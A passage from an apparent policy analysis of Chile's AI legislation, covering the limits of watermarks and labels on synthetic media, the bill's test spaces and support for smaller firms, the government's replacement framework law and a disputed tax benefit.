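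Watermarks survive ordinary copying better, but people can remove them on purpose. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao et al., 2024) describes an attack that adds noise to watermarked images and has a generative model rebuild them. It removed 93–99% of the marks made by one particularly resilient method, while older attacks removed at most 3%. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that alters the frequency patterns of images without information about which watermark they contain. After this attack, even the most robust watermark tested was detected in only 43% of cases.

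Detection software cannot reliably identify synthetic content that lacks marks. In the technical literature that Diez Ringele reviews, detectors perform worse on compressed video and on manipulations unlike those in their training data. A Chilean marking duty would therefore help identify content from companies and users who cooperate, but would do little against a determined fraudster.

Visible labels have modest effects on belief. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate, even when they were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". It occurred largely because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article. This is a good reason not to require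 the same label for a retouched photograph and an invented one.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI had written the message, some saw one saying that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were.

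Video may be even harder to discount. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which 175, 275 and 223 participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many relied on the confession when judging guilt, even after an explicit warning that the video was fake. A label would be a weak remedy for the person in such a video, and the power to have the video taken down under the imitations bill would matter more.

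## Test spaces, support for smaller firms and the government's replacement text

The 2024 text provides for supervised trials of new AI systems and measures for smaller firms to help companies with its duties. The government's replacement text would instead lighten the duties themselves, though by how much is unconfirmed.

### How a test space would work

Article 20 of the 2024 text, as the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia sent it to Congress, lets any body of the state administration open a test space in its own field. For example, the health ministry could supervise trials of diagnostic tools, and the financial regulator trials of credit scoring. Opening one is optional, whereas the EU AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one.

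Test spaces are for "prospective providers" of innovative systems that are not yet on the market or in service. The text sets no admission criteria and does not define "innovative". A trial lasts for a "limited period", with no maximum, and follows a specific plan. The bill is inconsistent about who writes that plan. Under article 20, the company and the public body agree on it, but under the definition in article 3, the public body designs it. The Technical Advisory Council was supposed to propose guidelines and minimum standards for test spaces, which might have settled these questions.

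Once a trial starts, the public body must provide guidance and supervision, look for significant risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy or the environment, and test whether the company's countermeasures work. The company must immediately mitigate any significant risk discovered. If it can't, the public body may suspend the trial temporarily or permanently.

The text exempts prospective providers from the bill's administrative fines during a trial if they respect the plan and follow the public body's guidance in good faith (article 21). It does not waive any duty, and fines under other laws, such as the data protection law, still apply. A clinic that hosts a trial would not have the exemption because it is an implementer, not a prospective provider.

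The exemption from fines is also narrower than it looks, because article 2 already leaves research and testing before launch outside the law, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company that works only with archived records would therefore face no fines even without the exemption. The exemption matters for trials with real patients, customers or job applicants. Article 20 does not expressly say that a test space can host such trials, although a trial without these people would have little point.

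The company is liable for any harm that the trial causes to third parties, even if it followed the plan. Article 21 does not mention fault, whereas the general rule on damages in article 28 requires it. Read literally, article 21 would make it easier to claim damages for harm caused during a trial than for harm caused by the finished product. But the president's message justifies the rule as a way to ensure sufficient diligence, which suggests that fault might still matter. The text does not require the company to have insurance, nor does it make the supervising body share the liability.

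The Chamber text still has a title on support for innovation, and Amunátegui and colleagues count the test spaces among the bill's strengths. According to mid-2025 slides from CCS, test spaces required authorisation from a body with regulatory or supervisory powers. If the Chamber text kept that condition, a public agency that funds start-ups but has no such powers could no longer open one by itself.

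### What smaller firms would get

Chilean law defines smaller firms as those with annual sales of up to 100,000 UF. The UF is an inflation-indexed unit of account worth 41,488 pesos in December 2026, so the ceiling is about US$4 million. Article 22 of the 2024 text contains three measures for these firms, and other articles take their size into account.

Few of these provisions bind the state. Article 22 provides only that the science and economy ministries "will foster measures aimed at" certain goals, so a firm would have little basis to sue if a training course never took place.

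| Measure in the 2024 text | What the state must do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Test spaces (article 20) | Public bodies "may" open them | Optional |
| Guidance and supervision during a trial (article 20) | A body that opens a test space must provide them | Binding |
| Exemption from fines (article 21) | The agency cannot collect the bill's fines if the company meets the conditions | Binding |
| Priority access to test spaces (article 22) | Foster it, for firms established in Chile and within the available budget | Intent |
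| Training and awareness (article 22) | Foster programmes suited to smaller firms | Intent |
| A voice in the advisory council (article 22) | Foster it by asking an existing small-business council for its opinions | Intent |
| Separate standards for high-risk systems (article 8) | Standards "may" vary with an operator's type and size | Optional |
| Size as a factor in fines (article 25) | The agency must consider it | Binding |

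Smaller firms had a weak voice in the council because none of its seats was reserved for them, and they presumably lost that voice when the Chamber removed the council. Article 1 of the Chamber text does add a general promise that the state will promote the use and development of AI and the infrastructure it needs. Amunátegui and colleagues point out that no other article explains how, and conclude that the promise has no concrete legal value.

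### A five-person company tests a diagnostic tool

Suppose five people in Valdivia develop software that checks photographs for skin cancer. Their company sells 300 million pesos' worth of services a year, which makes it a small firm.

The 2024 text does not apply to developers while they test cancer-detection software on archived photographs, as long as they respect fundamental rights. They must still follow data protection law. The exemption does not cover trying the software on patients at a public clinic, because that is a test in real-world conditions. The software is probably a high-risk system, since a missed cancer can kill.

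The company asks the health ministry for a place in a test space. If the ministry doesn't have a test space, the company's priority access doesn't help. Otherwise, the two agree that for six months a dermatologist will examine every patient before seeing the software's result. Two months in, the ministry's staff notice that the tool misses more cancers on darker skin. The company must act at once, perhaps by excluding patients with darker skin until it has retrained the model, or the ministry can stop the trial.

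The provisions would save the company money mainly by removing the risk of a fine. A serious infringement carries a fine of up to 728 million pesos, more than two years of the company's sales. The company would not be fined if, for instance, its documentation were incomplete. The ministry's guidance might also replace some paid legal advice.

Most other costs remain. The company still has to assess risks, write the documentation, build in record-keeping and secure the software. It also has to fund the trial, including the dermatologist's time unless the clinic covers it, and compensate any patient the trial harms. The text does not specify whether the ministry may charge for a place. In the EU, smaller firms generally enter test spaces for free.

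After the trial, the exemption ends and all the high-risk requirements apply. An EU company leaves a test space with a report it can use to help show compliance. The Chilean text has no equivalent, so the company in Valdivia might have to prove the same things again to the data protection agency, which is not required to take part in the trial. Separate standards for smaller firms could reduce the cost, but a regulator would have good reason to be cautious about lowering accuracy standards for a medical tool, because the danger of missing a cancer doesn't depend on the developer's size.

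### Whether the support offsets the burden

The president's message argues that test spaces would give companies legal certainty, help regulators understand the technology and speed up market access by removing bureaucratic barriers. It also argues that the bill's broad, simple standards suit a fast-changing technology better than detailed rules would.

Critics expect the burden to outweigh this help. Amunátegui and colleagues report that ALAI, the internet industry association, expects the bill to overload operators with administrative work, and its risk levels and liability rules to create legal uncertainty. Amunátegui and colleagues themselves object that adding a general AI law to existing rules for banking, health and transport raises costs and leaves it unclear which regulator is in charge. They also report a concern that the data protection agency would receive broad new powers without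 a clear budget increase. The same problem could affect test spaces, since supervising a trial takes staff.

Nobody in this dispute seems to have published an estimate of compliance costs in pesos. The closest comparison is the European Commission's estimate from 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. The underlying study multiplied the estimated working time for each requirement by labour costs. These figures are a poor guide to Chile, where wages are lower and the bill has vaguer requirements and no formal verification procedure.

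An average also hides the burden on small firms, because much of the compliance work does not shrink with the company. If compliance takes half of one person's time, it uses 10% of the labour in a five-person company and 0.1% in a company of 500. The 2024 text addresses this directly only by allowing separate standards, which it leaves to a future regulation. Test spaces reduce uncertainty more than cost, because a company can learn how a regulator interprets a word like "adequate" before it risks a fine.

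### What the replacement text would change

According to Olmos and Rivera, the text the government filed on 4 December is a framework law meant to enable the development, use and adoption of AI without prior authorisation. It focuses heavily on the state and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. Science minister Ximena Lincolao says it enshrines the "freedom to innovate".

The absence of prior authorisation changes little, because Boric's bill did not require it either, even for high-risk systems. A statutory freedom to innovate could stop a public body from creating its own permit. It is unconfirmed whether that freedom would override existing permits, such as any health authorisation for a diagnostic tool.

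The change to penalties is much larger. Without AI-specific fines, enforcement would depend on laws such as those on personal data, cybersecurity, computer crime and consumer protection. Some regulators have already begun applying their powers to AI. Amunátegui and colleagues mention a circular from the consumer agency, Sernac, on protecting consumers when companies use AI, and a consultation by the financial regulator on rules for AI in investment advice and algorithmic trading.

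The focus on the state is less clear. It could mean duties for public bodies that use AI, public investment in AI, or both. Only the duties would bring the text closer to the Universidad Católica proposal for audits of AI that decides people's rights or benefits.

In October, two months before the filing, Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) described the planned amendment as more flexible and without risk categories. If the filed text kept to that plan, most of the duties in the earlier texts would no longer apply to any system, because they depend on those categories. The table combines this plan with Olmos and Rivera's account. Several entries are inferences, because it is unconfirmed what happened to most individual provisions.

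| Provision | Chamber text | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels, including the list of prohibited uses | Remain, with changes | Probably disappear; individual bans could survive elsewhere |
| Risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity | Some requirements remain; details unconfirmed | All seven probably disappear as duties for high-risk systems |
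| Withdrawal of non-compliant systems and monitoring after release | Unconfirmed | Probably disappear in their current form |
| Voluntary incident reports | Definition remains; procedure unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Notice that people are dealing with AI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; would need a basis other than limited risk |
| Test spaces | Remain, probably with fewer bodies able to authorise them | Unconfirmed; survival would fit the minister's aims |
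| Priority access and training for smaller firms | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Smaller firms' voice in the advisory council | Presumably disappears with the council | Unconfirmed |
| Fines specific to AI | Remain | Disappear; penalties come from other laws |

If test spaces remain, they will need a different incentive, because a company that faces no AI-specific fines gains nothing from an exemption. The public body could offer guidance or, if the new text allows it, relief from sectoral rules.

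### The models behind it and the tax benefit

In August, T13 reported that the government was looking to the United States and Singapore for ways to encourage investment and innovation. Singapore has no law that regulates AI directly. Amunátegui and colleagues explain that it relies on rules for financial services and personal data, plus a testing framework and guidance that impose no particular duties on developers. They also describe Japan's 2025 AI law, which has no risk levels and mainly lays the groundwork for later laws and policies. A similar framework law in Chile would postpone most of the difficult decisions. That is less of a problem in Japan, which had already reviewed its laws for gaps, changed its copyright rules to allow AI training on protected works, and issued guidelines for companies.

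The draft's most contentious provision inside the government was a tax benefit. According to Cooperativa, Lincolao proposed 100% accelerated depreciation for technology companies, which would let them deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. Companies normally spread that deduction over several years. The finance ministry objected to the proposal's effect on public revenue.

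For example, a company that buys servers for 600 million pesos and writes them off over six years deducts 100 million a year. At an illustrative tax rate of 25%, that saves it 25 million a year. With full depreciation in the first year, it would save 150 million that year and nothing in the next five. The total tax saving is the same, but the state collects the money later and bears the cost of waiting. If many companies invested at once, the first-year loss of revenue could be large.

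The benefit would have done little for the company in Valdivia. A start-up that rents computing power has few assets to depreciate and cannot use a deduction until it makes a profit. Chile's tax regime for small companies already allows immediate depreciation. Large companies with expensive equipment, such as data centre operators, would have benefited most.

On 12 November, T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) reported that finance minister Jorge Quiroz's team had rejected the tax benefit. Olmos and Rivera's account of the filed text suggests that tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works are now left to the debate in Congress. Senators can discuss a tax benefit, but under Chile's Constitution only the president can propose one. The benefit will probably not return unless the finance ministry changes its mind or the president overrules the ministry.

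### The argument over rights

Lincolao's main objection to Boric's bill is that it follows European legislation centred on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. She wants to enable development, testing and experimentation "at all levels", and told Cooperativa in October that a country that only observes is a "passenger". *Ximena Lincolao* (Gómez, 2026), an interview from the same day, reports her view that the choice between innovation and safety is a false dilemma and that fear "paralyses". She accepts that AI will increase unemployment and proposes training in response.

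Experts whom Corvalán consulted in September warned that the challenge would be to reduce bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. In the opinion column *Ley de IA en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) also rejects a contest between those who want to accelerate the technology and those who want to restrict it. He asks which model of governance would both protect people and build Chile's own AI capacity. Lincolao could agree with that question, so calling the dilemma false does not answer the critics, who need to know which rule protects a person once the high-risk duties are gone.

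The government implies that other laws do. This is fairly convincing where a regulator already has the power to act, as in banking or consumer protection. Amunátegui and colleagues agree with much of it, but their proposal for sectoral rules also depends on Congress amending the sectoral laws where it finds gaps. They also repeat other researchers' warning that a flexible framework of principles may remain purely declaratory. Without amendments to the sectoral laws, a framework law would remove the general duties before the specific ones exist.

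They also record that in 2023 the Senate's committee on future challenges held that Chile was not ready for a framework law on AI and should first examine where AI exposes gaps in current law. That view is awkward for both governments, and the same committee is now handling a framework law. CNN Chile reports that the Senate is aiming for a rule proportional to each technology's context and actual impact, and supporters of either approach could argue that theirs meets this aim.

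Existing laws are weakest when a victim needs evidence. If the Valdivia company's tool misses a cancer after its launch, the patient can sue under ordinary civil law, with or without an AI law. To prove fault, the patient would need to know which version of the software analysed the photograph, what the company knew about its errors and whether anyone had tested it on similar skin. The 2024 text's rules on record-keeping, documentation and risk management would produce some of that information. Amunátegui and colleagues argue that a general AI law, if Chile wants one, should focus on creating evidence in advance for courts to weigh. A rule requiring this evidence could fit into the government's framework without risk levels, prior authorisation or new fines.
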